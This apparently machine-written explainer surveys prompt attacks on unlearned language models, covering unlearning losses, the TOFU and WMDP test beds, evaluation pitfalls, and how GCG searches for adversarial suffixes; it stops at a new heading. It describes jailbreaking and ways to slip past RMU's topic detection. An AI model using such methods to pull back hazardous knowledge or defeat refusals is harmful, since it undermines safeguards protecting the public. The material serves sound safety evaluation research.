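# Prompt attacks on unlearned language models: adversarial suffixes, few-shot examples, rewording and translation

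## How the main unlearning methods work and what a prompt attacker can change

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and pick up material their developers may later want to remove, such as a private person's details, long passages of a novel, or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers treat a new model trained on everything except the unwanted material as the ideal, but training one for each request costs far too much. Instead, they fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further to alter its weights, the billions of numbers it has learned.

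The older motive for unlearning is privacy. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model may answer factual questions about this person, who may want the data removed, and laws on the "right to be forgotten" increasingly support such requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, are concerned with misuse. Developers mostly guard hazardous knowledge by training models to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that an unlearned model would have no hazardous knowledge to reveal even after a jailbreak. Prompt attacks, which are attempts to recover unlearned knowledge by changing only the model's input text, test that claim.

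Unlearning methods usually use two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains data on which the model should perform as well as before. Without a retain set, the task would be trivial. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a useless model that forgets very well because it answers "I don't know" to everything.

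### Two test beds, TOFU and WMDP

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all, from seed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Since nobody had written about these authors before, a model can only learn about them from the experiment. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors) while keeping the rest. When the model was Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuning raised the word overlap between its answers and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is complete overlap. The design also provides a comparison model trained only on the authors to be kept (the retain set), which is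 rarely available with real data and shows how a model behaves when it has never learned about the forgotten authors.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from Li and colleagues: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The subject experts who wrote them deliberately avoided the most dangerous material and asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not show that it could build a weapon. Li and colleagues unlearn only the biology and cybersecurity parts because they doubt that removing the chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model's general ability.

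Guessing yields 25% on such questions, so the gap between 25% and the original model's score limits how large an effect an experiment can measure. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, an open model used in many of the experiments, scores 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. The gap for cybersecurity is therefore 19 points, about half the gap for biology. For this reason, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports mainly the biology scores.

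The two data sets also differ in what the method trains on. In TOFU, the forget set consists of the test questions themselves, so a method can do well by suppressing the answers to those particular wordings. Maini and colleagues warn that an algorithm may change the model's outputs only for prompts close to a given query, which would be a false promise of unlearning. The WMDP forget set has no questions, only biology papers from the database PubMed and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The method therefore has to generalise from documents to exam questions, and the easiest way to do that is probably to react to the topic as a whole. Rewording should therefore be the natural attack on TOFU models, and disguising the subject the natural attack on WMDP models. Researchers still use both data sets; *ICCU* (2026), a recent proposal for handling repeated unlearning requests, is one example.

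### Methods that lower the probability of the answer

All the methods minimise a loss, a number that training drives down by small adjustments to the weights. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the response to it in the data, $\theta$ for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. Let $D_f$ be the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over a set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, put the common methods into one frame:

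$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)]$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda \geq 0$ controls the weight of the retain set. The retain loss is usually $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the same loss used in the model's original training. The methods in this family differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

**Gradient ascent** flips the sign of ordinary training and uses no retain term:

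$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Minimizing this loss makes the forget-set answers less likely, but the loss has no lower bound. An answer with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7, one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, and one with probability one in a million contributes −13.8, so training can keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues find that in a simple classifier, the gradient from an already forgotten example keeps roughly its full size, so each step moves the model further from its starting point by about the same amount. In their TOFU runs, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

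**GradDiff** (gradient difference) adds the retain term:

$$L_{GD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Maini and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and draw one retain example at random for each forget example. They found that methods with a retain term beat those without, but the forget term still has no lower bound and the damage still spreads beyond the forget set. When they used GradDiff to remove 5% of the fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the remaining fictitious authors also became much worse. Answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed.

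Both losses depend only on the probability of a given $y$ after a given $x$. Neither contains a term for the same question reworded, translated, or placed after related examples, so any forgetting in those cases is a side effect of the weights that the different versions share. If an attack recovers nothing from a gradient-ascent model, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may have collapsed and lost the ability to answer anything. Only its scores on the retain set and on general tests can distinguish these cases.

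**Negative preference optimization**, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They borrowed it from a method for teaching models human preferences, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. They treat each forget-set answer as a worse response and drop the better one, which leaves

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

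The symbol $\pi_{ref}$ stands for the reference model, which is the model as it was before unlearning, and $\beta > 0$ controls how soon the pressure eases off. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient, the direction and size of the next adjustment, equals that of gradient ascent times a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{ref}(y|x)^\beta}$$

At the start the two models agree and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth, so answers that are already unlikely have less influence on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, they got reasonable results even when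 forgetting half of the authors, while other methods at the time struggled with a tenth.

The brake has a drawback, which Fan and colleagues call reference model bias. NPO measures how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to the old model's, however high that probability was. Suppose it cuts every answer to a hundredth of its former probability. An answer that the old model gave with probability 0.9 falls to 0.009, while one that it barely knew, at 0.01, falls to 0.0001. The well-learned answer is still ninety times more likely than the other. On TOFU's 5% split, Fan and colleagues found that NPO models differed most from a properly retrained model on the strongly memorised examples. If a prompt attack works against NPO at all, it would probably recover those facts first.

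The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes another leak, which earlier work named the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so when NPO makes one response less likely, others become more likely, and much of the increase goes to close paraphrases. A model that has stopped producing the trained sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre may become more likely to name historical fiction in a different sentence. In principle, the argument also applies to gradient ascent, which likewise lowers the probability of one string. This gives a reason to expect that rewording the question, or asking for the answer in another form, will work on this whole family of methods.

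**SimNPO** is Fan and colleagues' answer to the bias. They drop the reference model and divide by the length of the response:

$$L_{SimNPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma \geq 0$ is an optional margin. With $\gamma = 0$, the expression inside the average reduces to $\log(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|})$, up to the factor in front. The term $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical probability per token, so the pressure to unlearn an answer now depends on its current probability rather than its probability before unlearning. The division by length matters because length alone makes the total probability of a long response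 tiny. SimNPO should therefore balance unlearning better between hard and easy facts, and its TOFU scores come closer to those of a retrained model. But it still works by lowering the output probability of particular strings, and nothing in its loss protects it against paraphrase or translation any better than NPO.

### Methods that act on a whole topic

Li and colleagues took a different route with representation misdirection for unlearning, or **RMU**. They work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a text. The forget loss contains no answer $y$ at all. It takes every token $t$ of a forget-set document and pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a meaningless target:

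$$L_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\right\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

In this formula, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are documents from the forget set and the retain set, and $n_f$ and $n_r$ are their lengths in tokens. The vector $h_\theta(t)$ holds the activations at token $t$ of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ holds those of the frozen original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length one, which the experimenter draws once and keeps fixed. The number $c$ sets the target's distance along $u$, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term, and the double bars denote distance. The retain term penalizes changes to the activations on harmless text.

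For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues apply the loss at the seventh layer, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, and update only that layer and the two before it. The harmless text is ordinary Wikipedia text. Their first version steered the activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but they dropped this when tests showed that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked because it made the activations abnormally large.

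RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the later layers receive something close to random numbers. The scores they compute for the next token are therefore also close to random, and the model either answers wrongly with low confidence or produces nonsense. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes RMU as flooding the model with junk whenever the context looks hazardous. Removing the junk from the activations restores a good part of the knowledge but not all of it, so RMU appears to have a smaller, deeper effect as well.

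RMU's weakness is that it depends on the context looking hazardous. It trains the early layers to react to a kind of text but never updates the later layers, so the knowledge there remains untouched. The reaction also affects ordinary textbook knowledge that RMU was meant to spare. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, on the part of MMLU that covers introductory virology, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. This suggests that RMU works like a topic detector, which an attacker can get past by asking in a form that it fails to recognise. Łucki and colleagues use similar reasoning when they place their attack text before the question, because once RMU has detected a hazardous context, the noise persists through the rest of the prompt. Unusual phrasing, another language or a run of innocent examples might also avoid detection, without any search for attack text.

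RMU can look more robust in tests than it is. Dang and colleagues argue that the scrambled activations also corrupt the signal that an automated search uses to improve an attack string step by step. They count this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the knowledge is still in the model and the search lacked a usable signal for finding it. A failed search alone cannot show which explanation is right.

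**ELM** (Erasure of Language Memory), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to match a modified version of its original next-token probabilities, shifted away from what it would write as an expert on the topic and toward what it would write as a novice. This changes output probabilities across the whole subject but keeps the text fluent, so an attacker has no incoherent output to avoid triggering. A prompt that stops the model from writing like a novice might still succeed.

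Adversarially trained unlearning, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to resist, often builds on one of the losses above.

### What an attacker can see and what an attacker can change

Prompt attacks alter only the input text, while tampering attacks alter the model's weights or activations, for example by fine-tuning. This distinction depends on what the attacker alters during the attack, which is easily confused with what they can look at while preparing it. Some prompt attacks need very deep access to the model to prepare.

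| Access | What the attacker gains | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Text in, text out | Prompt attacks by hand or by trial and error: rewording, role-play, worked examples, translation |
| Output probabilities | The model's score for each possible next token | Prompt attacks that read off a preferred option behind a refusal, or that keep whichever wording raises the right answer's score |
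| Gradients | How each token of the prompt pushes a target answer up or down | Prompt attacks with an optimized prefix or suffix |
| The original model | Its answers and activations from before unlearning | Better aim for prompt attacks and tampering attacks alike |
| Weights that the attacker may edit | Control over the model itself | Tampering attacks: fine-tuning, deleting weights, cancelling directions in the activations |

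The rows are not in a strict order of increasing access. Somebody who can compute gradients nearly always has a copy of the weights and could tamper with them too, while the original model may be a free download even when the unlearned version is only available through a company's interface. The original is modestly useful to a prompt attacker. Łucki and colleagues built their attack string using six questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong, so that they spent no effort on facts that were never there. The original is more useful to a tamperer, because comparing activations before and after unlearning reveals the directions that the unlearning added.

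Optimized suffixes cause most of the confusion about whether an attack is black-box, meaning the attacker can only send queries, or white-box, meaning the attacker needs the model's internals. The best-known method of finding these suffixes, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Shankar and colleagues list it among the tools of a black-box attacker, while Łucki and colleagues count it as white-box. Each label fits one stage of the attack, because the search needs gradients from some model but the finished suffix is plain text that anyone can paste into a chat window. For a company that serves its model over the internet, the danger depends on whether a suffix found on an open model also works on the company's model, or whether outsiders can run the search with output probabilities alone.

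Researchers assume different attackers because they have different goals. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who sees output tokens and their scores but no internals. They leave fine-tuning out of their threat model because a company can always make unlearning the last step before deployment, though they report that fine-tuning on the forget set undoes RMU. Łucki and colleagues give their attacker both the unlearned weights and the original model. This suits models that anyone can download, and it also helps them test whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Prompt attacks are good evidence on this question, unlike fine-tuning on the forget set, because they add nothing to the weights. Any answer they produce was either still in the weights or came from the prompt.

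Computing the standard WMDP score requires more access than an ordinary user has. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A to D the model scores highest as its answer, regardless of what it would have written. Łucki and colleagues do the same so that a refusal cannot hide knowledge that remains in the model. A user who sees only the replies could get a refusal to every question that the model gets right under this scoring.

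Knowing the unlearning method is also a form of access. Shankar and colleagues describe a gray-box attacker, between the black-box and white-box ones, who knows the model's architecture or knows that a particular unlearning procedure has changed it. This information is usually public for an open model. It is very useful against RMU, because the attacker then knows to hide the topic at the very start of the prompt.

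## Deciding what counts as recovered knowledge

Suppose a prompt attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 50%. Whether that is a large gain depends on how much accuracy the unlearning took away. The recovered fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack brings back:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

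In a hypothetical example, a model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 50% under attack. It lost 40 points and regained 20, so its recovered fraction is one half. If it had scored 50% before unlearning, the same attack would have regained all the lost points.

The recovered fraction can mislead when the unlearning did little. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) tested a SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B that still answered 45.6% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, against 65.9% for the original. The strongest attack scored 41.4%, which is worse than asking the questions directly. The model had kept half of its original margin over guessing, even without an attack, yet its recovered fraction of about −0.2 looks like excellent robustness. Any report of the fraction therefore has to include the accuracy after unlearning.

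An attack prompt may also raise the original model's score. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that prompt attacks raised the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 70% to 75% on the biology questions. So some of an unlearned model's gain may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. Small samples also add noise, since chance alone moves a score near 25% by about four points either way on 100 questions.

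### What the tester knows, and answer forcing

Most attacks start from the forgotten question. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, give their attacker only the model's replies and output probabilities, but assume that the attacker knows which data set the developers unlearned. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, drop that assumption. Their attacker sees only text and has a list of retained questions, in which the forgotten names also occur. The attacker turns these questions into templates, tries names in them, and looks for unexpected refusals. Once the attacker finds a forgotten name, they fill in the templates with it and can reconstruct up to 95% of the forgotten questions. The attack recovers no answers, so it would score zero on accuracy.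 But if a clinic's model refuses only questions about one patient's HIV treatment, its refusals still disclose something private about that patient.

Testers usually know the right answer, so they can use a search program to look for a string that makes the model output it. If the right option is C, a program with enough freedom in choosing the string may find one that produces C even from a model that was never trained on the subject, and it might equally have found one for A. This is answer forcing, in which an attack produces the right answer even though the model doesn't contain the knowledge.

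The main remedy is a universal prompt, a single attack string used unchanged on every question. A string that always pushes the model toward answer C scores about 25%, because C is right about a quarter of the time. To score much higher with a fixed string, the model has to use the question in some way. Che and colleagues therefore made all their attacks universal, and developed them on 64 held-out biology questions. In one attack they also placed the string before the answer options, because otherwise the search might have copied the options into the string.

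Testing an optimized string on held-out questions shows whether it works beyond the practice questions used to find it. Diamant and colleagues draw the practice questions for their optimized prefix from the same test that they later score in full. If their practice set is as small as the six questions that Łucki and colleagues used, the overlap could add at most half a percentage point to the score.

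Even a universal prompt might raise accuracy above 25% without recovering any knowledge of biology, for example by making the model choose the longest option. Researchers can test for this by running the same attack on a control model that never had the knowledge, since its score cannot reflect recovery. TOFU comes with such a model, but WMDP would require one trained from scratch without the hazardous material. A check that takes less compute is to run the prompt search with a false answer key. If the search gets the model to output the designated wrong answers as often as the right ones, it is forcing answers rather than recovering knowledge.

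An example in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the control matters on TOFU. When told that the question is for academic research, a SimNPO model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. But the surname strongly suggests the answer. Maini and colleagues created the data by instructing GPT-4 to choose names that fit each author's birthplace, sex and year of birth, so a model that had never read about these authors could guess many of their birthplaces.

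### Many tries at one question

Some attacks try many prompts on each question and count a success if any of them works. A guesser who picks independently among four options each time is right at least once in $k$ tries with probability

$$1 - 0.75^k$$

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 25% chance of answering correctly in one try. The chance of at least one correct answer rises to 76% with five tries, 94% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 4,220 prompts per question, and its automated search has access to the true answer. Requiring free-text answers only partly reduces the risk of a correct answer by chance. If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each try, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent tries.

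Real models' guesses are not independent, however. Rybak and colleagues drew 1,000 replies to each of 100 WMDP questions from a GradDiff model and found the right answer for only 24 of them, although the formula predicts all 100. The model evidently kept giving the same wrong letters. Another model, trained to reply that it does not know, rose from 32% to 66% when sampled the same way. The formula therefore shows how many right answers luck could produce, but to measure how many it did produce, the tester has to attack a control model with the same number of prompts.

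The score also depends on whether the tester picks the best attack for the whole test or for each question. Diamant and colleagues report the highest whole-test score among three attacks. Random guessing would gain only about one point from this, ending near 26%. If they had instead credited every question that any of the three attacks got right, random guessing would have reached 58%. Crediting questions this way also overstates what an attacker could learn in practice, because someone without an answer key cannot tell which reply is correct.

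### Clues in the prompt

An attack prompt can contain the knowledge that it supposedly recovers. Diamant and colleagues had this problem with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model writes attack prompts for another, a judge model scores the replies, and the attacker revises its prompts. On WMDP, the attacker sometimes stated the answer in its introduction. They fixed the problem by having the judge check whether a reply merely repeated a fact from the prompt.

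Indirect hints were harder to deal with. An invented equivalent for TOFU would be a prompt that describes the years Carmen Montenegro spent in archives reading about medieval courts, then asks for her genre. The description never mentions historical fiction but makes it easy to guess. Diamant and colleagues found no reliable way to filter such hints and left PAIR out of their results.

An example from Rybak and colleagues has the same flaw. The attack is meant to recover the fact that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but the prompt counted as successful already says that she did. Che and colleagues kept a version of PAIR that writes one suffix for all questions, which leaves little room for hints about any particular answer.

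### Broken models that look robust

The standard WMDP scoring always produces a letter, even when the model would have written gibberish if it were generating freely. A model that can no longer answer anything therefore scores about 25% and looks perfectly unlearned. It still scores about 25% under attacks that fail to restore its ability to answer.

Some of the unlearned models that Diamant and colleagues attacked probably gave the same letter every time. Their SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B scores exactly 24.67% on the biology questions with three different sets of worked examples in front, and again under two attacks that put a scripted conversation before the question. RMU scores 24.67% with two of the sets of examples, and NPO and another method, OrthoGrad, repeatedly score 24.74%. On a test of 1,273 questions, these figures correspond to 314 and 315 right answers, while a random guesser's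 total would vary by about 15 from one run to the next. The repeated letter would be the correct answer to 314 questions. This is an inference from the scores, since Diamant and colleagues don't report the letters chosen. Repeated values of 26.57% on the cybersecurity questions fit the same pattern.

At least one of these models still had the knowledge. The SimNPO model scored 60.1% with an optimized prefix, so its 24.67% under the other prompts was a failure to answer, not evidence of forgetting. Counting how often a model picks each answer letter would reveal this problem with very little extra work.

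General-knowledge scores are another check. In Diamant and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, the most robust model is an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, which scores 26.6% under every attack. But it scores only 23.0% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 60.1% for the original model. Because it has lost the ability to take multiple-choice tests, its steady cybersecurity score is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

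MMLU can miss damage close to the forgotten subject. To test for this, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions in each field on topics bordering the hazardous ones. The original Zephyr-7B scored 98% on the biology set, while the RMU version, almost unharmed on MMLU, scored 47%. These questions are probably easier than intended, since the original models score 96% to 100% on them and only 42% to 69% on WMDP. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones, yet a 51-point drop on easy questions is still hard to dismiss.

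Fluency needs its own test, because a model may choose the right answers on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a paragraph. Che and colleagues use MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and report scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for GradDiff, TAR and RR. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and RR (representation rerouting) redirects activations, somewhat as RMU does.

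| Model | WMDP biology | Under best prompt attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 64% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 52% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 54% | 0.12 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 61% | 0.76 |

On the attack results alone, the three methods are almost equal. MMLU suggests moderate damage to GradDiff and TAR, while MT-Bench shows that they can hardly write. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in an unlearning score:

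$$S = \frac{(W_{original} - W_{unlearned}) - (U_{original} - U_{unlearned})}{W_{original} - 0.25}$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ is general usefulness, an average in which MT-Bench counts for half and two multiple-choice exams for a quarter each. A score of 1 means perfect forgetting with no loss of usefulness. RR gets 0.96, GradDiff 0.17 and TAR 0.09. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues guard against the same problem by taking the harmonic mean of nine usefulness scores, because one bad score lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

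### Answer format

Jang and colleagues looked at what models actually write when a question calls for a single letter. Only about 40% of the RMU model's answers (36.9% with the plain questions) were in the required format, compared with 95% on general-knowledge questions. This one model, on one set of questions, has three different accuracies depending on the scoring rule:

- 14.3% if every answer in the wrong format counts as wrong;
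- 38.7% if only the answers in the right format count;
- 30.2% if the highest-scoring letter counts, whatever the model wrote.

Under the first rule, a change in answer format can look like recovered knowledge. A prompt that only made the model reply with a letter could raise its score from about 14% to 30% without recovering any knowledge. Jang and colleagues think formatting explains many of the recoveries reported in earlier work.

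In their breakdown, the RMU model was right 39% of the time when it replied with a letter, but when it did not, its highest-scoring letter was right only 25% of the time, which is chance level. So the badly formatted replies hid no correct answers that the letter probabilities could reveal. RMU seems to have disrupted the model completely on some questions and only partly on others, and the overall 30% averages over both.

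### Scoring free text

TOFU answers are sentences, and the usual automatic score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. The ten-word reference answer to the genre question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A wrong reply that replaces the last two words with "Romance" scores 0.8, while the correct reply "Historical fiction" scores 0.2. Any cut-off between these values counts the wrong reply as a leak and the correct one as safe. A correct reply in another language may share no words with the reference.

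A judge model, which reads the reply and rates how much it reveals, can in principle do better. Gupta and colleagues use a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on TOFU. It gives each reply a leakage score from 0 to 1, and they count an attack as successful if the score exceeds 0.2. A human annotator who did not know the scores checked ten replies and agreed with the verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted plausible but false answers as leaks. In the third, it missed a reply that revealed the fact outright, scoring it 0.19. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

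Gupta and colleagues also report that the judge's scores correlate at 0.92 with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, across 1,280 replies. Such close agreement suggests that the judge seldom recognises a right answer in different words or a wrong answer in the same words, which are the main reasons to use a judge.

Rybak and colleagues chose a much stricter judge. It requires the full name when the answer is a person, defaults to no leak in unclear cases, and classes replies with scores around 0.8 as safe. It makes the opposite mistake of missing leaks. When a model answered the plain question about Hina Ameen with "Karachi", the judge scored the reply 0.20 and recorded no leak.

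These choices probably account for part of the large difference between two results for SimNPO models. One model leaks on 2% of plain TOFU questions by the strict judge, while another leaks on 80% of the prompts that Gupta and colleagues call direct, the closest in their set to simply asking, by the lenient judge. The models and forget sets differ too, so the choice of judge does not explain the whole gap. By the lenient judge, a model that has unlearned nothing scores only 87.5%. Since direct questions already reach 80%, the 75% average across all eight types of attack is poor evidence that clever prompting recovers more than direct questions do.

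### What forget quality measures

The same SimNPO model has a forget quality of 0.999, which looks like near-perfect forgetting. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test. Maini and colleagues start from the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i|q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

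Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $\hat{a}_i$ are five wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents correct for length. The formula uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact original wording. A model that knows the fact has a low $R$, since it assigns much lower probability to the wrong answers than to the paraphrase.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values of $R$ that the unlearned model gives on the forget-set questions with those from the control model, which never saw those authors. For each possible cut-off, it compares the share of questions below it in the two sets, and it reports the largest gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference,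 and a test with few questions often misses real differences.

TOFU's 1% split has just 40 questions, so a gap of 12 questions still gives a p-value of 0.054, above the customary threshold of 0.05. An unlearned model could therefore pass even if it clearly favoured the right answer on 12 questions where the control did not, nearly a third of the forget set. Differences between high p-values mean even less. Gupta and colleagues report 0.999 for SimNPO, 0.919 for NPO and 0.765 for RMU, which correspond to gaps of three, five and six questions.

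The 10% split has 400 questions, and the largest gap that passes there is under 10% of the questions, compared with 30% on the 40-question split. SimNPO's forget quality of 0.984 on the 10% split is therefore considerably better evidence. Gupta and colleagues ran their attacks only on the 40-question split.

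## Optimized suffixes and prefixes

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can use a program to search, token by token, for wording that recovers an unlearned answer. The string it finds usually looks like nonsense. Most of these programs are based on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced to bypass refusal training.

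### How GCG finds a suffix

The attacker appends filler tokens to a question and lets an optimization program change only those tokens. The attacker also chooses a target, the wording the reply should begin with. For the TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, a target in the style of Zou and colleagues would be "Sure, here is the genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in". It repeats the question and stops before the answer. A target containing the answer would make the suffix specific to that question. If the target were just "Sure", the program could meet it with a suffix that tells the model to ignore the question and tell a joke.

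Write $x$ for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H$ for the tokens of the target. The program tries to minimise

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

which falls as the target becomes a more likely start to the reply.

Each step of the search begins with a gradient. The model receives the token at position $i$ as a list with one entry for every token in its vocabulary, holding a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. A real prompt can contain only ones and zeros, but the program can still work out how the loss would respond if each entry changed slightly. Call this list of slopes $g_i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ then changes the loss by roughly

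$$\Delta L \approx g_i[b] - g_i[a]$$

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every possible swap. The estimate is crude because the slopes describe tiny changes and a swap is a large one, so the program uses it only to make a shortlist. At each position it keeps the $k$ tokens with the lowest values of $g_i[b]$. It then picks $B$ swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered prompt, and keeps the suffix with the lowest actual loss. The next step starts from that suffix.

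With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. If $k$ is 256, the shortlist has 5,120 of them, and if $B$ is 512, the program tests only a tenth of those, because testing takes the most computation. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position and then looks for a replacement token, while GCG considers all positions at once. This small difference had a large effect in Zou and colleagues' experiments, where GCG made the chat model Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt did so in 25%.

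To find a universal suffix, the program sums the losses and gradients over several questions. It starts with one question and adds the next once the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on small open models also worked on commercial models of the time. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

GCG's usual target, an affirmative opening, assumes that the model can answer but refuses to. An unlearned model might begin "Sure, here is the genre" and then name the wrong genre or continue with gibberish. Using GCG on an unlearned model therefore requires a different target. The forgotten answer is the obvious choice, but targeting it risks answer forcing, in which the optimized prompt makes the model produce the answer even if it no longer knows it.

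### Why the plain search fails on RMU

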